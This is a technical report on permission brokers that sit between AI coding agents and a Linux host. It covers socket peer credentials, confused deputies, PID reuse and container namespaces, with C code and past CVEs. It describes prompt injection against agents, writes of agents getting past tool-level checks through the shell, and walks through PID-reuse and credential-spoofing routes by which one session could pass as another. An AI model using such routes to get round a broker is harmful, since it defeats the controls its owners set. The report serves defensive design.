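# Permission brokers between AI agents and the host machine

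## What a permission broker does, and the Unix terms it needs

A permission broker is a local service that performs selected operations for an AI agent that is not allowed to perform them itself. The agent sends a request, such as reading a file or pushing a branch to a code server. The broker checks who is asking, compares the request with a policy that a person wrote, and either refuses or carries out the operation using its own access. The agent receives the result but not the password, key or account permission used to obtain it.

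Coding agents show most plainly why anyone would want a permission broker. In agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a language model reads a repository and chooses the next step, and a program around the model carries out that step by editing a file or running a shell command. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares such agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and finds that whatever the model outputs runs by default with the full authority of the user who started the agent. If Alice can read her SSH keys, delete her home directory and push to her company's main branch, then an agent she starts to fix a typo can do the same.

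The agent can read Alice's SSH keys, even though she never gave it them, because it runs under her account and the operating system checks permissions by account. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power a process has because of the account it runs under, without presenting any specific grant. Text editors and shell scripts have it too, and it does little harm as long as they do what the user wants.

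In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into a web page, an issue report or a source file, and the agent's model follows them as if they came from the user. The user's request, tool output and file contents all reach the same model, which, according to Li and colleagues, cannot tell them apart. Developers have trained and prompted models to resist, which lowers the attacks' success rate, but Commey (2026) points out in *Names Are Not Objects* that attackers who adapt to such defences keep getting past them. A check on the agent's requests cannot spot the difference either. Brightwave, a company that built a broker for its own research agents, notes in *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* that a request to delete a file looks identical whether the user wanted it or a line of white text in a PDF caused it.

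Checks inside the agent's own software don't help much either. Li and colleagues tested the three products named above and found access checks in individual tools, so a write that the file tool refused still went through the shell. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that even the most capable commercial products for supervising agents sit inside the same process trust boundary as the agent. An attacker who takes over the agent may then be able to reach the supervisor as well. A permission broker therefore runs as a separate process, under a separate account. Understanding how much protection this separation gives requires a few Unix terms.

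### Processes, accounts, descriptors and sockets

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps processes separate. A process must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or network connection, or to start another process. The kernel identifies each process by a number, the process ID (PID), and may reuse that number after the process exits.

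Every process runs under a user account, which the kernel identifies by a number, the user ID (UID). Most permission checks depend on that number. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, call the Unix model very coarse because, for privileged operations, the kernel distinguishes mainly between the superuser, who may do nearly anything, and everyone else. File permissions are finer, but they also depend on users and groups. Unix has no ready-made way to express "Alice's agent, working on this one repository, until this evening", so a broker has to make that distinction itself.

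When a process opens a file, the kernel checks permission and returns a small number called a file descriptor. The process then uses that number, instead of the file's path, to read and write. A process can also send a descriptor to another process. The kernel then adds a matching entry to the receiver's table of open files, and the receiver can use a file that it could not have opened itself. A broker can use this to give an agent one open file without giving it access to anything else in the directory.

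Processes pass descriptors to each other over Unix domain sockets, which are two-way channels between processes on one machine. According to Linux man-pages' *unix* (2026), a socket can be unnamed or bound to a path in the file system. A parent process typically creates an unnamed pair and lets its child inherit one end. If a socket has a path, any process with permission to reach that path can connect. Because the kernel provides the channel, it can report the process, user and group IDs at the other end. These IDs are called peer credentials, and Linux returns them through a socket option named SO_PEERCRED.

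### The running example

Alice has two agent sessions open on a Linux workstation. An agent session is one running instance of an agent, with its own task, workspace and permissions. The agents share an account created for them, separate from Alice's, and the broker has a third account.

| Party | UID | PID | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1000 | | Owns the work, wrote the policy, answers approval prompts |
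| Permission broker | 990 | | Holds the deploy key and may restart the development database |
| Session A | 1501 | 41200 | Agent working in one repository |
| Session B | 1501 | 41377 | Agent working in a different repository |

The broker runs under an ordinary account, not the superuser's. That account has only the permissions the broker's few operations need, so a bug in the broker can expose those operations but not the rest of Alice's machine.

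Session A asks to read config.txt, to restart the development database, and to push a branch using a deploy key, which is an SSH key that a code server accepts for one repository. The read request goes through the broker even though the file is in session A's own repository, because repositories often contain passwords and a policy can protect them only if the broker handles the reads. Commey made the same choice in ZTAC, a broker and sandbox for coding agents, although it made the system somewhat slower.

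### One request from end to end

The request to read config.txt goes through six steps.

1. Session A connects to the broker's socket and sends a short message that names the operation, "read", and the path, config.txt.
2. The broker asks the kernel who is calling. The answer is PID 41200 and UID 1501, which the broker matches to session A. It ignores any name that the message itself gives, because session B could write "session A" there just as easily.
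3. The broker works out what config.txt refers to. The path may be a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another one, and here it redirects to .env, where developers commonly keep passwords. The file behind the link is the resolved object: the actual file, program or network endpoint that a requested name refers to when the broker acts.
4. The broker looks up whether session A may read that object. The policy can allow the request, deny it, or require Alice's approval, and for .env Alice has chosen approval.
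5. If she agrees, the broker opens the file that it checked and returns the contents, or an open descriptor.
6. The broker records the caller, the object, the decision and the outcome.

The third step has to come before the fourth. A rule against reading .env fails if config.txt is a link to .env and the broker checks only the name "config.txt" before opening it. Commey traces many published exploits against coding agents to this mistake, in which a check approves a name that a later step resolves to a different object.

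The second trap is a check-to-use race, a change made after something is checked but before it is used. If the link changes between the fourth and fifth steps, after the broker has checked it, the broker may open a file that nobody approved.

The broker handles the other two requests the same way. To restart the database, it must identify which service the request refers to and restart only that service. For the push, it runs git itself with the deploy key and reports to session A whether the push succeeded, without exposing the key.

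### Who is trusted

A broker's designer should assume that the agent is hostile from its first request. Commey assumes that the attacker controls the model, the program around it and all code that the agent writes or runs, as though a prompt injection had succeeded completely. The attacker also knows the policy and may have planted files in the repository before the session began. Alice should therefore trust no process with UID 1501, and session B threatens session A's work as well as Alice's. If session A attaches an explanation to its request ("needed for the tests"), Alice may want to see it, but the broker can't let it affect the decision.

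The assumption is pessimistic, since most sessions will never involve an attacker, and it adds some inconvenience. But the protection doesn't depend on how often prompt injections succeed against the current model, so Alice doesn't have to estimate that rate.

The design still requires trust in the kernel, the broker and the person who writes the policy. A kernel flaw can let the agent escape its account, and a policy that allows too much will let even a correctly working broker do too much, although the broker will keep a complete record. Commey also trusts the person who answers approval prompts, and excludes from scope denial of service and secrets that the agent encodes in traffic the policy permits. The programs that a broker starts for an agent should not be trusted. A repository can contain configuration that git executes, so a broker that runs git in a repository the attacker has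 written to may run the attacker's commands.

This assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the same files and services. If Alice had started session A under UID 1000, it could have read .env directly without contacting the broker. Complete mediation means that every relevant operation passes through the broker's check, and it depends on how tightly the agent is confined.

### Where the design comes from

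The ideas are much older than language models. In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely, even if a user was malicious and could write and run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

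Commercial systems of the time fell far short of these requirements. In one Honeywell system, most of the supervisor program ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. The supervisor itself could not serve as the mechanism either, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. Li and colleagues found that the rules developers write into an agent's prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. A broker's separate account helps it meet the first requirement, confining the agent helps it meet the second, and keeping its code short helps it meet the third.

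A reference monitor decides what a program may do with its user's authority. A broker also acts with its own authority, which creates a danger that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes from experience at the timesharing company Tymshare. The company kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write there so that it could update a statistics file. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing data was lost.

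The compiler was a confused deputy, a privileged program induced by a less privileged caller to misuse its own authority. It had one authority from its licence and another from the user, and could not specify which it was using for which file. Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse output files in the system directory, but some users had good reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they had access to that file themselves.

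Alice's broker is a deputy in this position because it can use a deploy key and restart a database, and it accepts names from callers who can do neither. It must check each request against session A's permissions, not UID 990's.

OpenSSH, the widely used remote login software, has a helper of this kind. Provos and colleagues split its server into an unprivileged process that handles all data from the network and a privileged monitor. The unprivileged process must send the monitor a request for anything that needs special rights. The monitor validates each request, carries it out and returns the result. The set of valid requests is small and changes as the login proceeds. Some requests are valid only once, and an invalid request makes the monitor terminate. The unprivileged process never receives the server's private key and instead requests a signature from the monitor. Alice's broker treats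 the deploy key similarly.

After the split, about two thirds of the source lines, including libraries, ran without privilege. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. Several flaws that had given attackers superuser rights would no longer have done so, including some discovered only after the new version was built. The OpenSSH project's notes now describe the separation as mandatory.

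Provos and colleagues could rewrite the program they were protecting, but Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, wanted to confine unmodified programs. Earlier sandboxes, including one of their own, worked as filters, in which a supervising process allowed or denied each sensitive system call and the kernel then executed the allowed calls. This made check-to-use races possible, since a file name could come to refer to something else after the check but before the kernel acted on it.

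In Ostia, the sandboxed program can't make the sensitive call itself. A library sends the request over a Unix domain socket to a trusted helper, which checks the policy, opens the file and passes back the descriptor. (The paper calls this helper the "agent", while in this report the agent is the sandboxed program.) Delegation alone doesn't prevent every race, so the helper still has to open files carefully, but only this one program, which the designers control, needs that care. The part of the sandbox inside the kernel also shrank to 200 lines of C, from 1,400 in the designers' earlier filter.

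Unlike both predecessors, a permission broker has to identify which process is connecting to it. OpenSSH's monitor creates the process it serves and the socket between them, and Ostia gives each sandboxed process its own helper. But Alice's broker listens at a path in the file system, where session A, session B and anything else with permission to reach the socket can connect.

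## Creating the socket and reading the caller's credentials

File permissions on the socket limit which accounts can connect to Alice's broker, but they can't distinguish session A from session B because both use UID 1501. The broker also needs the peer credentials to tell them apart.

Some brokers don't read the caller's credentials. The February 2026 release of AgenShield, a broker for sandboxed agents, has no authentication layer and relies on the socket's file permissions and policy rules. Identifying each client from socket credentials is on its developers' list of ideas for later. On Alice's machine, such a broker would have to give both sessions the same permissions.

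### Where to put the socket

The broker should create its socket in a directory that the agents can't write to. In this example, Alice has created a group with ID 1600 and added the agents' account and the broker's account to it.

| Object | Owner | Group | Mode | Who can do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /run/permbroker | 990 | 1600 | 0710 | The broker can create and delete files; group members can only reach files whose names they know |
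| /run/permbroker/sock | 990 | 1600 | 0660 | The broker and group members can connect |

The last three digits of a file's mode set permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. On a directory, execute permission is called search permission and lets a process reach the files inside. According to the Linux man-pages, a process needs write and search permission on a directory to create a socket there, and write permission on the socket to connect to it.

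Whether a process can delete a file depends on the permissions of the directory, regardless of who owns the file. If session A could write to /run/permbroker, it could delete the broker's socket and create its own with the same name. Session B would then send its requests to session A. The parent directories need the same protection, since an agent that could rename /run/permbroker could replace the whole directory.

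A repository is therefore a bad place for the socket, and /tmp isn't much better. Linux normally stops users from deleting each other's files in /tmp, but any process can take the socket's name by creating a file there before the broker starts. AgenShield's default path is under /var/run, but its documentation's example of a custom path uses /tmp.

The socket file's mode is a less reliable protection outside Linux. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, does not specify the effect of socket permissions, and some older BSD systems ignore them, so the Linux man-pages advise against relying on them in portable programs. On such systems, the directory's mode has to restrict access to the socket.

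### Accepting a connection

The following C code creates the socket, waits for one caller and asks the kernel who it is. It leaves out most error handling.

```c
#define _GNU_SOURCE      /* makes struct ucred available */

struct sockaddr_un addr = {
    .sun_family = AF_UNIX,
    .sun_path   = "/run/permbroker/sock"
};

int listener = socket(AF_UNIX, SOCK_STREAM | SOCK_CLOEXEC, 0);
unlink(addr.sun_path);             /* left over from the last run */
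bind(listener, (struct sockaddr *)&addr, sizeof addr);
chown(addr.sun_path, -1, 1600);    /* the owner stays 990 */
chmod(addr.sun_path, 0660);
listen(listener, 16);

int conn = accept4(listener, NULL, NULL, SOCK_CLOEXEC);

struct ucred peer;
socklen_t len = sizeof peer;
if (getsockopt(conn, SOL_SOCKET, SO_PEERCRED, &peer, &len) == -1
        || len != sizeof peer || peer.pid <= 0 || peer.uid != 1501)
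    close(conn);                   /* refuse the caller */
```

The broker calls `unlink` first because `bind` creates the socket file and fails if one already exists. A new socket file has every permission except those that the process's default mask removes, so the broker sets the group and mode explicitly. It does this before calling `listen`, so no process can connect while the file still has its initial permissions.

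`accept4` returns a new descriptor, `conn`, for this connection. The `SOCK_CLOEXEC` flag makes the kernel close the descriptor in any program that the broker starts. Without the flag, the git process that the broker runs for session A's push could inherit the listening socket and every open connection.

For session A, the kernel fills in the structure like this:

```
struct ucred {
    pid_t pid;    /* 41200 */
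    uid_t uid;    /* 1501  */
    gid_t gid;    /* 1501  */
};
```

For session B, it returns 41377, 1501 and 1501. Only the PID differs, and the broker can't use it as a lasting identifier for a session because the kernel may reuse PIDs. The PID also belongs to whichever process called `connect`, so if session A starts a shell and the shell connects, the broker receives the shell's PID.

A UID check alone excludes only other accounts. According to the *exec approvals* documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the approval socket has mode 0600 and the caller must have the same UID as the service. An agent running under the same account would pass both checks. OpenClaw also uses a secret token and a short time limit, but the token helps against such an agent only if the agent can't read the file that holds it.

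The broker must call `getsockopt` on `conn`, because `listener` holds the broker's own credentials. *af_unix* (Biederman, 2010), a change to the Linux kernel, shows that when a process calls `listen`, the kernel stores that process's credentials on the listening socket so that it can copy them to callers later. A broker that called `getsockopt` on `listener` would get its own PID and its own UID, 990, for every request. If its policy trusted UID 990, it would trust every caller. This mistake is easy to miss in testing because the call succeeds and returns plausible numbers.

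### When the kernel records the credentials

The credentials that SO_PEERCRED returns may be hours old. The kernel records them when a process calls connect(), listen() or socketpair(), and doesn't update them if the process's credentials later change.

- `connect`: the kernel stores the caller's credentials on the broker's new socket and copies the listening socket's stored credentials to the caller's socket. Each side can then look up the other.
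- `listen`: the kernel stores the credentials of the process that is starting to listen.
- `socketpair`: the kernel stores the credentials of the process that created the pair on both ends.

If a broker creates a socket pair and gives one end to an agent, much as OpenSSH's monitor does, SO_PEERCRED returns the broker's own credentials on both ends. The broker therefore can't use it to identify the agent, and has to record which agent each socket connects to.

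Tikhonov (2023), in *UNIX(7)*, a message to the kernel and manual-page mailing lists, described a server that started as the superuser, listened on a socket and then switched to an ordinary user. A client that connected later still received UID 0 and GID 0 as the server's credentials, although according to the manual it should have received those in effect at the time of `connect`. Iwashima (2023) replied that the kernel can't determine who owns the other end when a program requests the credentials, so it records the owner earlier, when it can. A server that calls `listen` again after changing user updates the record for later callers. Tikhonov concluded that the manual was incomplete. It had omitted `listen` for years, but the 2026 edition includes it.

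The server in this exchange had changed user, so the stale answer misled its clients. Alice's broker has the same problem if it starts as the superuser and then drops to UID 990, or if a service manager opens the socket and passes it to the broker. An agent checking that it has reached the real broker would then see UID 0. Starting the broker directly under UID 990 avoids this.

A stale record on the agent's side matters more, because a process can pass an open connection to its children or to another process, and SO_PEERCRED still identifies the process that opened it. Suppose a launcher running as Alice (UID 1000) connects to the broker, switches to UID 1501 and starts session A without closing the connection. Every request from session A over that connection would then appear to come from UID 1000. This doesn't happen if the launcher closes its own connections and the agent connects only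 after it has changed account. The code above also refuses UID 1000, so this mistake would produce an error and grant no extra permissions.

The broker can do little about a session that deliberately passes on its own connection. Even if session A couldn't give its connection to session B, it could read B's requests and submit them as its own. Lutomirski (2014), in *net*, quotes Simo Sorce making a similar point in a 2014 kernel debate. Sorce wanted a service to give different containers different information, and he argued that only the opener of the connection mattered, because a process that has received the information can pass it on. The argument also applies to a broker, as long as the permissions belong to the session that opened the connection. The broker should never raise those permissions because of something that arrives later.

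### Credentials attached to each message

Linux can also attach credentials to individual messages. If the receiver turns on the SO_PASSCRED option, each message arrives with an SCM_CREDENTIALS control record, which has the same three fields as before. This seems useful for a broker that keeps connections open for hours, since it might reveal that a different process has started sending.

But the sender can influence what the record contains. If it specifies no credentials, the kernel fills in the sender's PID, real UID and real GID, whereas SO_PEERCRED returns the effective UID. A process's real UID normally belongs to the user who started it, and the kernel uses its effective UID for most permission checks. The two differ when a user starts a set-user-ID program, which runs with the permissions of the account that owns the program file. If Alice, whose UID is 1000, runs such a program owned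 by the superuser, the real UID is 1000 and the effective UID is 0.

According to Linux man-pages, an ordinary sender may instead specify its effective or saved UID, but it must give its own PID, and the kernel rejects anything else. A sender with CAP_SETUID can specify any UID, and one with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can specify the PID of any existing process. (These privileges, which divide up the superuser's power, are called "capabilities" in Linux, but Hardy uses the word differently.) Tirado (2018), in *pidns*, couldn't think of a legitimate use for this outside debugging and suggested a switch to turn it off by default.

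*Linux peer_cred Mischmasch* (McVittie, 2014) compares SCM_CREDENTIALS to a passport check in which a traveller with several passports chooses which to show, and SO_PEERCRED to identifying the traveller from security cameras. On camera, the traveller can wear a mask, but has only one face at a time and doesn't choose a new one for each question.

Capturing credentials when each message is sent causes a worse problem. A privileged program often writes error messages to whatever output its parent process gave it. If that output is a connection to the broker, the message can carry the privileged program's identity even though an unprivileged process arranged for it to be sent, which makes the program a confused deputy. Lutomirski (2014), in *Linux peer_cred Mischmasch*, calls the per-message mechanism "terminally broken" and says nobody should use it. He traces its use of the real UID to CVE-2013-1979,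 an earlier vulnerability.

Lutomirski doesn't like SO_PEERCRED either, but considers it less bad. To exploit it, an attacker would have to get a privileged program to open a connection for them, which he hopes is much harder than getting the program to write something. That seems a sound reason for Alice's broker to read SO_PEERCRED once, immediately after `accept4`, and to leave SO_PASSCRED off.

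### Groups and security labels

`struct ucred` contains only one group, although a process can belong to many. For session A, it contains GID 1501 but not the session's other group, 1600. A broker whose policy refers to groups also needs the socket option `SO_PEERGROUPS`, which returns the additional groups. *add SO_ getsockopt options from linux v4.13* (Nagy, 2017) lists it among the options new in Linux 4.13.

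Before then, a service had to take the UID from SO_PEERCRED and look up the user's groups in the system's user database. In *net*, the patch that introduced SO_PEERGROUPS, Herrmann (2017) explains why this is unreliable. The lookup returns the groups the user would receive by logging in now, which may differ from those of the calling process. It may also query a server over the network. If the lookup needs the service that is waiting for the answer, both can wait forever.

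SO_PEERGROUPS reads the same stored credentials as SO_PEERCRED. If the broker's buffer is too small, the call fails with ERANGE and returns the required size, so the broker can retry with a larger one. In *Make use of SO_PEERGROUPS in order to populate list of auxiliary groups*, a discussion among developers of the D-Bus messaging system, McVittie (2017) asked whether the list is guaranteed to include the primary group. A broker can add the GID from SO_PEERCRED to the list so that the primary group is included either way.

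SO_PEERSEC returns a security label, a text string that a kernel module such as SELinux or AppArmor assigns to processes and uses in its access rules. The label is useful to the broker only if such a module is active and its rules give agents meaningful labels. The broker can use it to tell the two sessions apart, which it can't do by UID, as long as they have different labels. An agent can't change its own label unless the rules allow it. As with SCM_CREDENTIALS, the receiver can also get the label with each message, by enabling SO_PASSSEC.

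### FreeBSD and macOS

FreeBSD and macOS use LOCAL_PEERCRED instead of SO_PEERCRED. It returns an `xucred` structure with a version number, the effective UID and a list of groups. A program should compare the version number with XUCRED_VERSION before using the other fields.

FreeBSD captures credentials at the same points as Linux. Debian's *UNIX(4)*, a copy of FreeBSD's manual page, states that a server receives the client's credentials from the time of `connect` and a client receives the server's from the time of `listen`. Each side can influence the credentials the other receives only by making its call under different effective credentials. FreeBSD can also send credentials with messages through LOCAL_CREDS, which provides both real and effective IDs. On a stream socket, it provides them only with the first read.

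The PID is harder to get. According to the documentation of unix-cred, a Python library, `xucred` includes the PID only on FreeBSD 13 and later. On macOS, a program has to request it separately with LOCAL_PEERPID, an option defined in Apple's *bsd/sys/un.h*. The same file defines LOCAL_PEERTOKEN, which returns an audit token, a longer record that identifies the process. Since the PID and the UID come from separate calls on macOS, a broker shouldn't assume that the two values describe the same moment.

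Libraries can hide these differences. Rust's standard library has one function for reading peer credentials on all these systems, but on FreeBSD it returns no PID, even though newer versions of FreeBSD could supply one. If Alice moved her broker from Linux to FreeBSD, it might compile without changes but lose its only way to tell session A from session B. A broker that needs a PID should refuse to start if the platform doesn't provide one.

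| Interface | System | What the broker receives | When the kernel records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO_PEERCRED | Linux | PID, effective UID, effective GID | `connect`, `listen` or `socketpair` |
| SCM_CREDENTIALS | Linux | PID and, unless the sender states others, real UID and GID | Each message |
| SO_PEERGROUPS | Linux 4.13 and later | Additional groups | As for SO_PEERCRED |
| SO_PEERSEC | Linux with a security module | Security label | When the connection opens |
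| LOCAL_PEERCRED | FreeBSD, macOS | Effective UID and groups; PID on FreeBSD 13 and later | `connect` or `listen` |

### Callers in containers

Many people run agents in containers, where a process can have one UID and PID inside the container and different ones outside. The kernel does this with namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of part of the system. A user namespace translates UIDs and GIDs, and a PID namespace does the same for PIDs.

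Suppose session A runs in a container, where it has PID 7 and UID 0, normally the superuser's number. On the host, the file /proc/41200/uid_map holds the translation:

```
0 1501 1
```

Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* (2026) explains the three numbers as the first UID inside, the first UID outside and the length of the range. A UID *u* in the range therefore becomes 1501 + (*u* − 0) outside, and UID 0 becomes 1501. When session A connects, the numbers depend on where the reader is:

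| Who asks about session A | PID | UID |
|---|---|---|
| Session A itself | 7 | 0 |
| A broker on the host | 41200 | 1501 |
| A broker in another container that has no translation for UID 1501 | 0 | 65534 |

The values in the last row are placeholders. PID 0 means the caller has no PID in the broker's process namespace. UID 65534 is the default that Linux substitutes for a user it can't translate, so many unrelated callers can share it. A broker should refuse callers with either value. The simplest way to avoid these placeholders is to run the broker on the host, where every agent has a real PID and UID.

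In *Support unix domain sockets across namespaces* (2010), the cover letter to his kernel changes, Biederman warned that Linux could report the wrong PID and UID when the two ends of a socket were in different namespaces. The kernel had been storing these IDs as plain numbers. His changes made it store references to the process and its credentials instead, and convert them to numbers only when a program requests them. Two programs in different namespaces can therefore read different PIDs and UIDs for the same connection, so the same process should read the credentials and compare them with the policy.

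An agent can't use a user namespace to impersonate someone else. Since Linux 3.8, an ordinary process has been able to create one and make itself UID 0 inside it. But without extra privileges outside the namespace, it can map only its own effective UID, so the broker on the host will still read UID 1501.

A container without its own user namespace has no such translation. Its UID 0 is the host's UID 0, even if the container lacks most of the superuser's powers. A flaw in containerd, which runs containers for systems such as Docker and Kubernetes, depended on this. *CVE-2020-15257* (Karp, 2020) reports that one of containerd's helper programs accepted commands from any caller with an effective UID of 0. A malicious container running as UID 0 with otherwise reduced privileges could therefore have the helper start processes with more privileges than the container had. The kernel reported the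 UID correctly, but the helper treated UID 0 as proof of more authority than the container had. The container could reach the helper because of the kind of socket the helper used.

### Abstract sockets and TCP ports

containerd's helper listened on an abstract socket, a Linux variety whose name begins with a null byte and has no connection to the file system. File permissions mean nothing for such a socket. Linux man-pages note that changing its owner or mode has no effect on who can connect.

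NCC Group's *Abstract Shimmer* explains that a container with its own file system generally can't reach a socket at a path on the host, but any process in the same network namespace can reach an abstract socket. Containers that shared the host's network could therefore connect to containerd's helper. Karp strongly advises against sharing namespaces with the host, and recommends running containers under a UID other than 0. Containers already running under the old helper remained vulnerable after an upgrade, so they had to be restarted.

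SO_PEERCRED works on abstract sockets, so a broker could identify its callers. But only the broker's own code would keep out unauthorized callers, and any local process in the network namespace could bind the socket's name whenever the broker wasn't running. A socket at a protected path avoids both problems, and a container can still use it if Alice mounts the socket's directory inside it.

A TCP port on localhost, the address a machine uses to reach itself, gives the broker even less information. The caller is probably on the same machine but could be running under any account. Dumazet's *af_unix*, a fix to the kernel's handling of these records, notes that only Unix domain sockets ever set the caller's PID field. On Linux, asking a TCP socket for SO_PEERCRED succeeds but returns PID 0 and a UID of −1, so the code above tests the values as well as the result of the call.

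AgenShield offers an HTTP port on localhost for environments that can't use Unix domain sockets. This fallback, documented as a last resort, doesn't run commands, write files or supply secrets, but it can read files and make web requests if the policy allows them. AgenShield would have no kernel record of the caller to use in applying different rules to different sessions, so anyone who needs such rules should turn the fallback off.

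### Keeping the kernel's answer intact

A service can read the caller's credentials correctly and still act on the wrong ones, as happened in snapd, the service that manages Ubuntu's Snap packages. snapd runs as the superuser but lets any local user connect to its socket, so it relies on peer credentials to decide who may use its sensitive functions.

*Local privilege escalation via snapd socket* describes a flaw that Moberly discovered in snapd. In a debugger, Moberly saw the service receive the correct UID, 1000, from the kernel. The service then turned the credentials into text, joined them to the address of the caller's socket, and later parsed the text to recover the UID. The caller chooses that address, and the parser could mistake part of it for the UID, so an ordinary user could pass as the superuser.

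Ubuntu's advisory *Snap Socket Parsing* (2019) confirms that versions 2.28 to 2.37 incorrectly validated and parsed the address during access checks. It lists the flaw as CVE-2019-7304 and states that a local attacker could use it to gain administrator privileges. Moberly reported the flaw to the developers on 25 January 2019. The corrected version, 2.37.1, was on the stable channel by 1 February, before the flaw became fully public on 12 February.

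*This bug was fixed in the package snapd* (Strandboge, 2019) describes a security update that made the service validate the text with a stricter pattern. Moberly had recommended removing the joining and parsing instead. That is the better rule for a new broker, because a stricter pattern has to handle everything a caller might put into the text, while a number that the broker never turns into text can't be confused with the caller's input.

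Alice's broker should therefore keep `struct ucred` in its record for each connection and pass that record to the code that checks the policy. If the broker uses HTTP over its socket, this takes some care, because many web libraries give request handlers only a text address for the caller. The broker can log the PID and UID as text, but it should never read them back from the log to make a decision.

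## From a process ID to a particular program

On Alice's machine, the UID in `struct ucred` can't separate the two sessions, so the broker has to start from the PID. Linux has a directory tree, /proc, in which the kernel presents each running process as a set of files. A service that knows a caller's PID can look up several things there:

| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| /proc/41200/exe | A link to the program file that the process is running |
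| /proc/41200/cwd | A link to its working directory |
| /proc/41200/cgroup | Its control group, which service managers and container software use to keep related processes together |

The broker could use the last entry to determine that PID 41200 belongs to session A. But the PID was recorded when the caller connected, and /proc describes whichever process has that number now, which may be a different one.

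### How the lookup finds the wrong process

Suppose Alice's policy lets session A restart the development database but doesn't let session B do so.

1. A process in session B connects to the broker, and SO_PEERCRED returns its PID, 41377.
2. The process exits, but a child that inherited the connection keeps it open.
3. The kernel works through the other free numbers and eventually gives 41377 to a new process in session A.
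4. The broker reads /proc/41377/cgroup and finds session A's control group.
5. The broker restarts the database for session B.

All the information the kernel returned was correct at the time. In *We need a get_peer_cgroup syscall to get container information from calling process* (Red Hat Bugzilla, 2014), Simo Sorce used a similar example to explain why a service can't safely use a PID to look up a process in /proc.

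How soon a PID comes round again depends on how many PIDs there are and how fast processes start. The traditional Linux limit is 32,768. Boccassi, in *PID FDs*, gives 2^22, or 4,194,304, as the highest possible limit, after which the numbers wrap around. On a machine that starts an assumed 10,000 processes a second:

- 32,768 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 3.3 seconds
- 4,194,304 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes

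At 100 processes a second, the times are about 5.5 minutes and 11.7 hours. An agent can keep a connection open that long. Boccassi notes that starting a process takes no privileges, so the agent can also control how quickly PIDs are used up. Limiting how many processes it may have at once doesn't prevent this, because each one can exit immediately. A higher PID limit makes accidental reuse rarer but doesn't protect against a hostile agent.

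### Why a start time doesn't help enough

polkit, a service that decides whether an ordinary program may have a privileged one do something for it, tried to make PIDs unique by adding the process's start time. When a user approved certain actions with an administrator's password, polkit remembered the approval for up to five minutes. It accepted similar requests in that time if they came from the same PID and /proc showed the same start time. Every two seconds, it checked that the process still existed.

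In October 2018, Jann Horn reported that two processes could have the same PID and start time. The kernel recorded a new process's start time before assigning its PID, and a program could prolong the gap. A process could therefore have an old start time and a newly freed PID. polkit might then mistake it for the process that the user had approved. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-6133* (2019) lists the flaw's severity as 6.7 out of 10.

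*Compare PolkitUnixProcess uids for temporary authorizations* (Bícha, 2019) made Debian's package compare UIDs as well. This stops one user from taking over another's approval, but it wouldn't protect session A from session B, because both have UID 1501. Kernel developers also changed process creation, in the Linux kernel's *fork*, to record the start time later. They expected this to make the start time much harder to control, but didn't claim that PID and start time had become a reliable identifier. polkit still falls back on the pair when it has nothing better, although its own documentation calls that design "known broken".

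In *Starttime verification is not sufficient on linux*, David proposed that polkit keep the process's stat file in /proc open, because reading from that descriptor fails once the process has died. Linux now has a kind of descriptor designed for this purpose.

### pidfds

A pidfd is a file descriptor that keeps referring to the same process even if the kernel later reuses that process's PID. Since Linux 6.5, a server can get a pidfd for its caller by passing SO_PEERPIDFD to `getsockopt`. The kernel takes it from the same stored record as SO_PEERCRED, so it refers to the process that called `connect`.

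Linux 6.5 also added SCM_PIDFD, which attaches a pidfd for the sender to each message. According to *what is a pidfd*, a sender with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can make that pidfd refer to another process. Alice's broker doesn't need SCM_PIDFD and should use SO_PEERPIDFD instead.

The broker also shouldn't take the PID from `SO_PEERCRED` and convert it with `pidfd_open`. If the caller has already exited, its PID may have been reassigned, and the pidfd would refer to the wrong process. On a kernel older than 6.5, a broker that depends on `/proc` lookups should refuse to start.

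After a process exits, the kernel can reuse its PID even if a pidfd for that process is still open. Brauner (2025) explained this in *Add getsockopt(SO_PEERCGROUPID) and fdinfo API to retreive socket's peer cgroup id* to Iwashima, a kernel developer who had assumed otherwise. The broker therefore needs to take care whenever it converts the pidfd back to a number to read /proc.

### The order of the lookup

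In this code, `read_cgroup` stands for a function that reads /proc/PID/cgroup, and `REFUSE` ends the request. The code leaves out the closing of descriptors.

```c
int pidfd = -1;
socklen_t n = sizeof pidfd;
if (getsockopt(conn, SOL_SOCKET, SO_PEERPIDFD, &pidfd, &n) == -1)
    return REFUSE;

pid_t pid = pidfd_getpid(pidfd);       /* 1. find the current number */
if (pid <= 0)
    return REFUSE;

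if (read_cgroup(pid, group, sizeof group) == -1)    /* 2. read /proc */
    return REFUSE;

struct pollfd p = { .fd = pidfd, .events = POLLIN };
if (poll(&p, 1, 0) != 0)               /* 3. is it still running? */
    return REFUSE;
```

The broker has to check that the caller is still running after it reads /proc/41200. The kernel can't reuse a PID while its process is running, so if the caller is still running after the read, /proc/41200 described the caller throughout the read. If the broker checked first, the caller could exit and its PID could be reused before the read.

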